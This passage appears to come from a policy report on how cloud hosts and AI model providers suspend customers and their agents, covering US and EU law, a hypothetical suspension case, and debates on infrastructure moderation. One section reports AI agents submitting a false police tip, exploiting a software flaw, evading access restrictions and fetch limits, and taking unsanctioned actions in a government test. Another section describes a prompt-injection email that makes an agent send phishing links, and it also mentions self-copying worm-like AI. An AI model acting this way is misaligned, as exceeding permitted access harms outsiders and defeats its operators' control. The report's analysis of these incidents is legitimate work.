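Parler also relied on a Seattle ordinance against discrimination in contracting based on political ideology, according to Mind Matters (2021). No general federal law gives businesses that protection. Amazon moved the case to federal court, and a judge later sent it back, as The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court* reports. Months after Parler lost service, the two companies were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

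### When refusing a customer breaks antitrust law

Parler's antitrust claim failed because Parler had no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had agreed on anything. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, covers agreements between companies, and similar behaviour by two companies does not prove an agreement. Parler argued that Amazon had treated the two networks differently, but Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it. An Amazon executive also swore that the companies had never discussed Parler.

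A company acting alone can violate antitrust law by refusing a customer only under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which concerns monopolies. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a business may generally choose its customers if it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and gave up sales to weaken this rival by refusing to sell it ordinary lift tickets even at full price. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

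OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor looked a little like the Aspen case, because OpenAI was ending years of sales to a company whose coding tool competed with its own. But Cursor would first have had to prove that OpenAI held a monopoly, which would be difficult while Cursor was selling access to Claude and Gemini. OpenAI could also have justified the cutoff by citing its fear that SpaceX would train models on answers from OpenAI's models. A travel company cut off by OpenAI would have an even weaker case, because dropping a customer in another industry does little to protect a monopoly in AI models.

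European competition law can be stricter with dominant companies. In *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that if a dominant company built its platform for outside developers, such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access. Model providers also build their APIs for outside developers. A customer would still have to prove that its provider was dominant, and the provider could justify the refusal on grounds such as security.

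### Why constitutional due process does not bind a provider

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state governments, but not private companies, to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A restaurant owner can usually demand notice and a hearing if a state agency revokes the restaurant's licence, but only what the contract or another law provides if Anthropic closes the restaurant's account. The First Amendment also restricts only governments, and the judge in the Parler case noted that Parler had not even tried to use it against Amazon.

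Courts treat a private company as part of the government in only a few situations. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed the main ones: the company performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, the government compels the company's decision, or the two act together. The court held that hosting other people's speech is not such a function. Running a model for paying customers probably isn't one either, even if many people depend on it.

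Government pressure on a provider can give the customer a constitutional claim. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing banks and insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not threaten those companies to punish the group for its views.

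To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words, tone, and power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo regulated the companies she spoke to, which made her suggestions hard to ignore. Senator Joe Lieberman had no direct power over Amazon when he called on companies to drop WikiLeaks in 2010. Techdirt's *A Few More Thoughts On The Total Deplatforming Of Parler* still describes his pressure as probably unconstitutional, and as more worrying than Amazon's decision.

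Customers may find it hard to prove that government pressure caused the cut-off. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully. The platforms had removed similar posts before officials contacted them, and had continued to use their own judgment. The plaintiffs also had to show that the government would probably harm them again, because they wanted an order against future contacts.

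After these two cases, a customer needs evidence linking a particular threat to the provider's decision to cut it off. Officials seldom put such threats in writing, and a provider that hopes to stay on good terms with its regulator has little reason to help. Even a customer with good evidence may receive no damages. In July 2025, an appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

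The customer would also have to show that the government was targeting speech. An official who cut off a campaign group's agents to silence it would plainly raise a First Amendment problem, but the operator of a refund agent would struggle to show that anyone was trying to suppress its views. When a government issues a direct order, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, due process and the limits of the statute matter more.

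### What protects the provider in court

A provider sued in the United States may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law is best known for protecting websites from liability for their users' posts, but subsection (c)(2) also protects providers that restrict, in good faith, access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Amazon raised Section 230 against Parler, and the judge denied Parler's request for an injunction without mentioning the statute.

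The protection covers restrictions on material, so it fits many agent cases poorly. Amazon could plausibly claim it for suspending a network full of violent posts, but OpenAI could hardly have claimed it for dropping Cursor, since OpenAI's objection was to Cursor's owner. If a provider stops an agent from sending fraudulent emails, the emails could count as objectionable material, but the provider may have been responding to the agent's conduct as a whole. A provider can also lose the protection by acting in bad faith. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company accused of blocking a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons.

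Companies have free-speech rights of their own. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts, and required them to explain those decisions to affected users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said choosing and arranging posts in a feed such as Facebook's is expression that the First Amendment protects. A state may not override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views.

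That reasoning applies less obviously to a cloud host. People reading a shop's website do not see it as part of a collection edited by AWS, and most do not know that AWS hosts it. The court also left open how the First Amendment applies to services other than feeds, such as private messages and payments. Goldman's blog nonetheless suggests that forcing Amazon to host a site could raise a First Amendment problem, since Amazon might not want to be associated with the site's content.

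Model providers have a somewhat stronger argument, because they decide how their models should answer and may regard those decisions as expression. But suspending a customer for suspected fraud has little to do with anyone's views. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves the removal of content to an AI tool. The same question could arise for account suspensions, since many begin with an automated check. *Moody* therefore leaves legislatures more room to regulate cut-offs by hosts than to regulate which posts appear in a feed, but the Court didn't specify how much.

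### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries that serve customers in the EU, wherever the company is based. Both businesses and consumers can use it. The Act places more duties on online platforms than on other hosting services. A hosting service stores information at a customer's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as a social network or an app store does.

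| Article | What the company must do | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Publish its restrictions clearly and enforce them proportionately | All intermediaries |
| 15 | Report on its content moderation every year | All intermediaries except small ones |
| 17 | Give affected customers specific reasons | All hosts, including platforms |
| 20 | Run a free internal complaints system | Online platforms except small ones |
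| 21 | Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | Online platforms except small ones |

Under Article 17, a host that suspends a customer because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms must explain why by the time the suspension takes effect. Most of the American contracts do not require this. The host must describe the facts it relied on, identify the law or contract term, disclose any use of automation, and explain how the customer can challenge the decision. An email that names a policy but not the conduct that broke it would not meet these requirements.

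Cloud computing counts as hosting under the act, whose preamble gives it as an example. According to the preamble, a cloud company that provides the infrastructure for someone else's website does not become an online platform just because that website is public. AWS and Google Cloud therefore owe most cut-off customers reasons under Article 17, but not the complaints system in Article 20 or the out-of-court dispute settlement in Article 21.

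A platform's customer has at least six months to complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which cannot be left to software alone. Certified outside bodies can then hear the dispute, normally within 90 days, though their decisions are not binding. A business that sells an agent through an app store could use both procedures if the store removed the agent, but neither if its cloud host suspended the machine the agent ran on.

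Whether Article 17 applies also depends on why the host acted. It does not apply when the host cuts off a customer over an unpaid bill or because it distrusts the customer's new owner. Its application to a hijacked machine is less clear, because the host may object to malicious files stored on the machine, which are information, or to attacks coming from it, which look more like conduct. Lawmakers wrote the act mainly with posts, pages and listings in mind, so they did not need to settle how far it covers a program's behaviour.

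It is unsettled whether the act applies to model providers at all. A customer could argue that an API is a hosting service because it receives and often stores the customer's text. Some APIs also keep uploaded files and past conversations for an agent to use later, which looks like ordinary storage. The provider could reply that storage is incidental because customers pay it to generate new text. It could add that its model produces this text, while the act defines hosting as the storage of information that the customer provides.

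The provider seems to have the better argument when its API answers a request and keeps only temporary logs. The customer's argument is stronger if it has stored documents or long-running conversations with the provider. A court might also split the service, treating file storage as hosting and text generation as something else. The customer might then be entitled to reasons for losing its files but not for losing the model, which would be strange if the provider had suspended the whole account at once.

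### Why the switching rules help customers who leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, makes it easier to change cloud providers. A contract may not require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The old provider must then help move the customer's data and applications, normally within 30 days, and keep the service running in the meantime. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the switch.

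A customer triggers these rights by deciding to leave a provider. Constantin, writing about OpenAI and Cursor, points out that the rules don't protect customers whom the provider drops. A suspended customer could give notice that it wants to switch and then demand its data, but the act does not make clear whether the provider must unlock a suspended account to hand the data over. The act also does not require another provider to accept the customer.

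The act's rules cover services that provide shared, adjustable computing resources on demand. A cloud host fits that description well, but it is less certain that a model API does. Even if the act covers model APIs, the customer could take its stored prompts and answers but not the model.

Article 13 of the Data Act may be more useful to a customer that has been dropped. It applies to contract terms that one business imposes on another without real negotiation. Such a term is presumed unfair if it lets the stronger party end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, taking into account how easily the other party could switch. This seems to protect businesses like a small operator on standard terms. However, the article covers only terms about data and related liability, so the operator would have to show that losing its account was a matter of access to data. It would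 also have to argue that an indefinite suspension amounts to ending the contract.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation covers only services that help businesses make sales to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. These services must give a business reasons when they restrict it, and usually 30 days' notice before they remove it entirely. The regulation would protect a lamp shop that a marketplace removed, but not if the shop lost its cloud account or access to its model.

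In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the regulation, arguing that newer laws had made most of it unnecessary. The proposal would keep some provisions temporarily because other EU laws refer to them. The regulation remains in force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the repeal. Repeal would change very little for operators that depend on cloud hosts and model APIs.

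### One suspended company, in Ohio and in Lyon

A Google Cloud customer described a typical small-company problem in a forum post, *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*. Google had suspended the systems behind the customer's live product without warning. The customer had appealed but had not yet received a reply. The post gives only one side, and the company may have had good reason to stop a hijacked system quickly. But Google had not identified the credentials or machines involved, so the customer did not know what to repair.

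Suppose a bookkeeping company with nine employees uses AI agents to prepare tax filings for 300 clients. The agents run on Google Cloud and use Claude through Anthropic's API. On Monday morning, both accounts stop working, and each provider sends an email that gives no reasons. The filings are due on Friday.

If the company is in Ohio, it can ask Google on Monday for the basis of the suspension and submit an appeal. If Google replies within its usual two business days, an answer should come by Wednesday. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the company, and the email may already meet that requirement. The company can formally notify Anthropic of a dispute that day, but if they don't settle, it must wait 45 days before beginning arbitration in San Francisco.

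The company could ask a court for an injunction sooner, because Anthropic's arbitration clause allows urgent court orders. It would have to show that it would probably win its case, even though it doesn't know why it lost service. Suing might reveal the reasons, since a provider normally has to defend its decision to oppose the request. Amazon filed its response the day after Parler sued. But lawyers for an emergency hearing would probably cost far more than the company spends on either account in a year.

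If the company is in Lyon, it can demand a proper statement of reasons from Google under Article 17. Google should have provided one on Monday if it acted because of the company's information. If Google acted for another reason, it may not owe a statement, and the company cannot tell from a bare email why Google acted. The company can make the same demand of Anthropic, but Anthropic may reply that its API is not a hosting service.

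The company can complain to Arcom, the French regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act, which can pass the complaint to the regulator in the country where the provider has its main EU office. Nothing guarantees a decision by Friday. The company could also claim compensation for a breach of the act, but it would have to show what it lost because it wasn't given reasons, separately from what it lost because of the suspension itself. Irish law governs its contract with Anthropic, and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin after the same 45 days.

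If the customer gives notice to switch under the Data Act, the process could take three months. It would do better to restore a backup, if it has one, with another host on Monday afternoon and connect its agents to a different model. It would then have until Friday to test the new model.

The 300 clients have no contract with Google or Anthropic, and Google Cloud's terms expressly deny rights to outsiders unless the terms state otherwise. If a client has to pay a late-filing penalty, it can claim the money only from the bookkeeping company, which would then have to try to recover the money under contracts that exclude most of its losses.

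## Should providers police what their customers' agents do?

A provider's contract usually lets it cut off a customer whose agent is harming someone else, but US law rarely requires the provider to look for such agents. People who want more policing argue that agents can harm outsiders who have no contract with anyone involved and no way to stop the agents. Opponents expect providers to act clumsily, explain little and give in to governments because they are so far from the harm. Both sides mostly had websites or very large AI projects in mind, so their arguments need adjusting to apply to agents such as one that handles refunds.

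### What agents have done to outsiders

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and said nobody had forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they first heard of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them. The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it.

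Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour during the company's testing and daily work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including those of federal, state and local agencies, when it should have stopped. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's site. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal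 evaluations.

In August, an outside tester reported worse behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that in nine of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so this rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

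Anthropic or an outside tester was running the model in all these cases, so none involved a provider policing a customer. But they show how little outsiders can do for themselves. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for almost three months without knowing that a model had written it. A small business would probably be slower than Anthropic to notice that its agent had done something like this, and might never notice.

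A model provider can also search its records after the event, if it has kept them. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude read the 9.2 million that a first pass had selected for closer review and found no other case as severe. Anthropic notified everyone affected. A cloud host could not have done this, because hosts do not have the transcripts. However, Anthropic was searching its own tests, and a provider that has promised a business customer not to keep logs would have nothing to search.

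### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments can't enforce AI rules if they rely on what AI companies report about themselves. They want the companies that rent out computing power to act as intermediaries, in four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects customers' models and data from theft, and protects widely used models from attacks that could stop the services built on them.
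- **Record keeper.** It keeps basic information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real person or company.
- **Verifier.** It checks who customers are and, in broad terms, what they are doing, such as whether a training run is large enough for the customer to have to report it.
- **Enforcer.** It limits or ends access for customers that break the rules. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm.

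Few people object to cloud providers protecting their customers' models. The dispute is mainly about enforcement. Enforcement depends on verification and record keeping, because a provider that doesn't know who its customers are or what they are doing can only guess whom to cut off.

Companies in other industries already police their customers under rules set by law. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in cases that regulations specify, and banks keep records and block illicit payments. Cloud providers themselves have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material. Criticizing his own decisions, Cloudflare's chief executive said that a private company has no legitimate authority to decide what is acceptable. Legal duties partly answer that complaint, because the company is applying a rule that a legislature or regulator wrote.

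The analogy is weaker when the provider is enforcing its own acceptable use policy, as in most of the cut-offs of the past two years. It also depends on a clear rule. Checking a licence is simple, but deciding whether an agent's behaviour is "undesirable" requires the kind of judgement that made Amazon's and Cloudflare's decisions controversial. Heim and colleagues give undesirable behaviour as one of the grounds for disabling an AI system.

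Their proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like. It leaves out services that sell access to a ready-made model, although Heim and colleagues add that the same roles could help if lawmakers wanted to regulate those services. The proposal therefore doesn't cover the company that reads the refund agent's requests, and it covers the company that rents out the agent's machine only if the customer uses an enormous amount of computing power.

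### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to verify their customers' identities, and Microsoft was among the first to suggest such rules for AI computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how such a scheme might operate in the United States.

The government would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer performs. Cloud providers already bill customers for the hours they use each chip, and can convert those hours into operations. If a customer passed the threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report the customer to the government if it matched an official high-risk profile. The government could also order providers to refuse particular customers. Providers would need to cooperate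 with one another, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them and stay below the threshold at each.

Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in export controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent one through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a cloud provider can monitor how much computing a customer uses and stop service at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

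President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, adopted part of this approach. It called for US clouds to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. It also required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on customer identification in January 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal kept some of its legal basis because it also rested on an order from Trump's first term. But the order that Heim and colleagues had used as their main example of clouds keeping records for the government was no longer in force.

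In June 2026, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Verifying the identities of its corporate customers would have helped only a little, because this does not reveal their employees' nationalities.

### Why rules for large training runs miss agents

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but manages only 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

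10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the developer would pay about $43 million. The chips would still perform less than a third of the 10²⁶ operations set as the threshold in Biden's order. Reaching it would take about 32,000 chips for the same period, or the same chips for more than nine months.

The lamp shop's agent uses far less computation. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. If the shop's model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and a refund takes a dozen requests of 5,000 tokens each, the refund requires 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. One of the developer's chips could do that in 30 seconds. At 200 refunds a day, the shop would use about 9 × 10²⁰ operations in a year, and it would take more than 110,000 such shops to reach the threshold.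 These assumptions are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The shop's cloud host would not record these operations, because they run on the model provider's chips.

Lowering the threshold would not fix the problem. An agent can do harm with very little computation, and sending the police a false tip probably takes less than issuing a refund. A threshold low enough to cover such an agent would apply to almost every business that uses AI. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning would not hold if the scheme also covered small businesses.

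Egan and Heim were concerned with the development of powerful models and did not intend their threshold to catch agents. They left oversight of the models' everyday use as a possible later step.

### Identifying agents and the people behind them

For agents, knowing who is responsible for an action would be more useful than knowing how much computing power it took. *Visibility into AI Agents*, the 2024 study that foresaw websites turning away agents without suitable identifiers, took this approach.

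An identifier could work like a licence plate. The agent would attach a tag to each request, and a registry would record the operator behind each tag. If the tip to the Philadelphia website had carried a tag, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July. They would first have needed a reason to look, since the tip had gone into the spam records, but a website could also use the tags to automatically set aside every tip from an agent.

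The same website shows why people might resist such tags. Some people with information about a murder want to stay anonymous, and they might reasonably ask an agent to submit a tip. A registry that revealed the operator only under a court order would hide their identity from the website, but not from the registry itself or from a government that could force the registry to identify them. A fraudster could also leave the tag off, and websites would then have to decide whether to refuse all untagged traffic, including traffic from people.

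Some agents may have no traceable operator. Someone might open an account with a stolen card, start an agent and disappear, or an agent might copy itself to machines that nobody gave it. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a worm-like AI system trying to acquire more computing power for itself. They recommend ensuring that anyone who obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity, which would stop an agent from opening an account in its own name.

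Identity checks would not stop an agent from running on a hijacked machine, because the verified customer there is the victim. Hijacking is therefore the strongest argument for letting a cloud host enforce the rules. If the agent uses an open-weight model, no model provider can refuse its requests, so the host may be the only company that can stop it. The victim would usually want the host to act, but systems built to detect hijacking also flag innocent customers, as Google's mistaken suspension in November showed.

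### Why some scholars want infrastructure companies to stay out

Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) gives the theoretical case against policing by infrastructure companies. In the older model of censorship, a government punishes a speaker directly. Online, a government can instead threaten to hold liable the private company whose services the speaker needs. The company then has a reason to silence the speaker to protect itself, even when a court would have found the speech lawful. Balkin calls this collateral censorship. He thinks social networks may moderate but owe their users duties of trust, while basic internet services should be open to all.

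The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, took a similar view after Amazon dropped Parler in January 2021. It argued that infrastructure companies should "simply refuse to be chokepoints at all". A speaker depends on many of these companies at once and may have to satisfy the strictest of them, often without knowing that the company exists. These companies also have little contact with the people affected, and removing a whole site is cheaper for them than studying one complaint. EFF cited large websites that had gone offline because of a complaint about a single document. It expected such cutoffs to hurt people with less power than Parler's users, and pointed out that Zoom had recently blocked a university event with activists from Black and South African liberation movements.

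In Techdirt's *The Slope Gets More Slippery*, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society accepted that dropping Parler made commercial sense for Amazon. But he worried that regulators, having seen a host take a whole service offline, might expect hosts to police the internet with tools that also block lawful material.

Zittrain (2021), in *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation*, predicted growing pressure on infrastructure companies to moderate content. When social networks miss harmful posts, people who accept that the networks should remove them will ask the infrastructure companies to do so. The same may happen with agents. If OpenAI and Anthropic become good at refusing fraudsters, some fraudsters will run open-weight models on rented machines, and people who want them stopped will ask cloud providers to do it.

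Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, worries about infrastructure moderation, but when he tried to argue that Amazon was wrong to remove Parler, he found that he couldn't defend the argument. Amazon had about 32% of the cloud market, so Parler could have gone elsewhere, and he thought it had trouble finding another host because of its own reputation. He compared it to a tenant no landlord wants. He would have been more concerned if the government had demanded the removal or if Parler had had no alternative.

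His answer depends on other suppliers deciding independently. If every supplier reacts to the same headline, a customer can lose all of them even though none has a monopoly. And an operator that loses its account because of an automated error may look suspicious to the next provider it approaches, even though it hasn't earned a bad reputation.

Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure* offers a compromise. The closer a company is to the basic internet connection, the more it should consider only whether something is legal. Companies closer to the audience have more freedom, and more responsibility, to apply their own standards. Infrastructure companies fall in between and should be more reluctant to act than social networks.

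It is hard to decide where a model provider belongs on this scale when its customers run agents. EFF compares a host to the owner of a building that a publisher occupies. The owner doesn't write the publisher's books, but a model provider's system composes the agent's messages and chooses its next step. The lamp shop gives the instructions, and the provider's model writes the email to the customer. The provider therefore has more responsibility for what the agent does than a landlord has for a tenant's books. This weakens the argument that the provider should stay neutral, though the argument still applies to the company that rents the shop a machine.

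### Goodman's case for a limited role

Infrastructure companies once left moderation to the websites that used them. Goodman argues that this arrangement broke down when some websites stopped moderating. He lists three objections to moderation by infrastructure companies: it harms people who did nothing wrong, it happens in secret, and it exposes companies to government pressure. He considers all three reasonable but thinks they justify regulating the practice, not forbidding it. His rules would require companies to act proportionately, openly and fairly, a standard taken from the Manila Principles, which civil society groups wrote in 2015.

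The most important rule for agents is that whoever is closest to the harmful material should act first. If a host learns that a website contains a death threat, it should tell the website's operator, who can read the context and delete one post. The host should act only if the operator does nothing, and then with the mildest measure likely to work. For example, it might suspend a service briefly to show that its warning is serious, or slow it down. It should withdraw service completely only after milder measures have failed.

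Goodman adds that a company with little context should limit itself to harms that need little context to recognise, such as a specific threat to kill someone, which often excludes nudity. Companies should also consider how easily the customer could find another supplier. Removing an app from Apple's store does more damage than refusing to register a web address, because there are hundreds of registrars.

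Some registrars have tried to write such limits down. In 2020, a group published a framework committing them to act against malware, phishing and a few other technical abuses. They agreed in general not to act against website content, with exceptions for child sexual abuse, illegal opioid sales, human trafficking and credible incitement to violence.

This division suits agents well. A cloud host can often recognise an agent that is spreading malware without reading anyone's opinions, and it would have no reason to judge the political views in an agent's emails. Refund fraud falls between these cases. A false refund looks the same as a real one until somebody checks the order, which is a good reason to leave refund fraud to the shop and the payment firm.

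The objections also carry different weight for model providers and cloud hosts.

### Harm to people who did nothing wrong

A model provider can often avoid penalizing innocent users because it can act against a single request, conversation or end user. When a provider suspends an account shared by two hundred shops because one of them committed fraud, either the provider or its customer has usually failed to take a narrower measure.

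A provider's more common mistake will be to stop legitimate work that resembles misuse. A security firm hired by a bank to test its defences may send the same requests as a thief, and the text alone doesn't show whether the bank agreed. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in the summer blocks some harmless coding requests for similar reasons.

Commercial incentives make such mistakes more likely. Goodman describes payment firms that refused to serve booksellers and story archives because they carried lawful sexual material. Each customer was so small that dropping it was cheaper than answering questions about it. A model provider has the same reason to be too strict if it faces a scandal or a fine for every harmful agent but loses only a few hundred dollars for every innocent customer it drops. If lawmakers punish providers for missing bad agents, they should also make them pay for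 wrongful suspensions.

The objection applies almost fully to a cloud host. The host may be able to block a machine's outgoing traffic while leaving the machine running. This is better than suspending the whole account, but it still stops the agent's good actions along with its bad ones. Few small businesses keep their services on separate subscriptions, the way the Israeli military unit did when Microsoft cut off only some of its services.

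### Decisions made in secret

Goodman relies on research that found almost no infrastructure companies disclose anything about their moderation decisions. Secrecy harms customers, who cannot correct a mistake without knowing what it was, and the public, who cannot tell whether a company treats similar customers alike.

A model provider has less reason to be secretive with its customer, since it usually knows which requests caused the problem and could show them. It may fear, sometimes rightly, that a precise explanation would help a fraudster evade the next check, but it could often name the requests without describing how it detected them. The lamp shop that lost access during a product recall could have explained the four hundred identical complaints if it had been shown them.

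Outsiders have a different problem, because the transcripts that would show what an agent did to them are private. The police in Philadelphia could not have demanded a customer's transcripts just because they received a strange tip. A provider that discovers harm can still tell the victim what happened without publishing the conversation, as Anthropic eventually did with its own agent.

A cloud host often can't explain a suspension in much detail, because it acts on a complaint or unusual traffic and has not seen the agent's reasoning. It can at least pass on the complaint and identify the machine involved, which Google Cloud did not do for the customer it suspended over "hijacked resources". Asking hosts for fuller reasons could lead them to inspect private data. Heim and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on billing and usage records, but those records contain very little information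 about an agent.

### Pressure from governments

Goodman's third objection should worry model providers' customers more than cloud hosts' customers. A host that gives in to a government usually has to take something offline, and people notice, as they did with WikiLeaks. A model provider can give in without anyone noticing, for example by making its model refuse questions about a protest or by declining requests from one campaign group's agents while everything else keeps working. The ability to block specific requests protects innocent customers from clumsy decisions, but it would also make the provider more useful to a censor.

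Governments have already used less subtle methods. Goodman cites a report that state-owned telecommunications companies in Vietnam took Facebook's servers offline until Facebook agreed to censor more posts. In 2026, the US government persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a model and ordered Anthropic to withhold two of its models from foreigners. Both demands concerned whole models. There is no public evidence that an American provider has secretly blocked a particular group's agents for the government, but customers would struggle to detect this.

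Record keeping creates a similar risk for both kinds of company. A cloud that verifies every customer's identity has a list of who rents its machines, and a registry of agents would show who runs them. These records could help investigators find a fraudster or help a hostile government find a journalist. Keeping fewer records would protect the journalist better than promising to refuse government demands for them, but it would also make it harder to trace an agent that harmed someone.

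Regulation can reduce the risk by requiring governments to make demands in writing, under a specific law, and subject to court review. It can also increase the risk by giving a government new powers over the companies. Goodman's answer therefore works better in a country whose courts are willing to overrule its officials. Where courts are unwilling, Balkin's preference for open access has an advantage, because a host that never cuts off lawful customers at its own discretion can more easily refuse when an official asks it to cut one off.

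### When the closest company can't act

Goodman's rule gives a sensible order for who should intervene when an agent misbehaves. The operator should act first because it knows what the agent was supposed to do and can see what it did. The model provider, which can read the requests, should come next, and the cloud host should usually come last. But the operator may be unreachable or may be using the agent to commit fraud.

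Suppose a criminal sends the lamp shop an email containing hidden instructions at two in the morning. The agent follows them and starts sending the shop's 6,000 customers a link to a fake payment page. The owner won't see a warning until breakfast, but the model provider can see the agent repeatedly writing the same suspicious message and can stop that conversation within minutes. The provider should then tell the owner what it stopped. It has no reason to suspend the account, since the shop did nothing wrong and needs the agent in the morning.

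If the shop runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, no model provider is watching. A customer who receives the link may complain to the cloud host. The host should try to reach the owner first, but it can't wait six hours while the emails go out. It could block the machine's outgoing email and leave the website and order records alone. If the agent switched to another channel, the host could stop the machine.

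A host could ask every customer that runs an agent to provide, in advance, an emergency contact and a way to pause the agent. Goodman observes that hosts already judge a website less by individual posts than by whether it moderates at all. Hosts could treat agent operators the same way, acting sooner against one that repeatedly ignores warnings than against one that responds and fixes the problem.

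The rule also needs a way for complaints to reach the right company. The customer who received the fake link probably doesn't know which model the shop uses, and the host may not know either. Unless the shop tells them, they can't send the complaint to the company that could have stopped the conversation. An agent identifier would help, even if it named only the model provider and kept the shop's identity private.

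## What would a fair procedure for cutting off an agent require?

A fair procedure would give the agent's owner notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an impartial review and a remedy if the cloud host was wrong. In an emergency, the host can provide all of these after stopping the agent, as long as it does so quickly. For example, the host may be right to block the lamp shop's email at two in the morning before hearing from the owner, but the block becomes unfair if nobody then explains the outage or answers the owner's support request.

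### What the Manila and Santa Clara Principles require

The *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability*, which civil society groups published in 2015, apply to all kinds of companies that carry or store other people's material. They say a company should hear its customer before restricting anything. In exceptional circumstances it may act first, but someone must review the decision as soon as practicable. The company should use the least restrictive technical means, and restore the material if the customer wins an appeal. The principles also say governments should not use informal pressure to get material removed.

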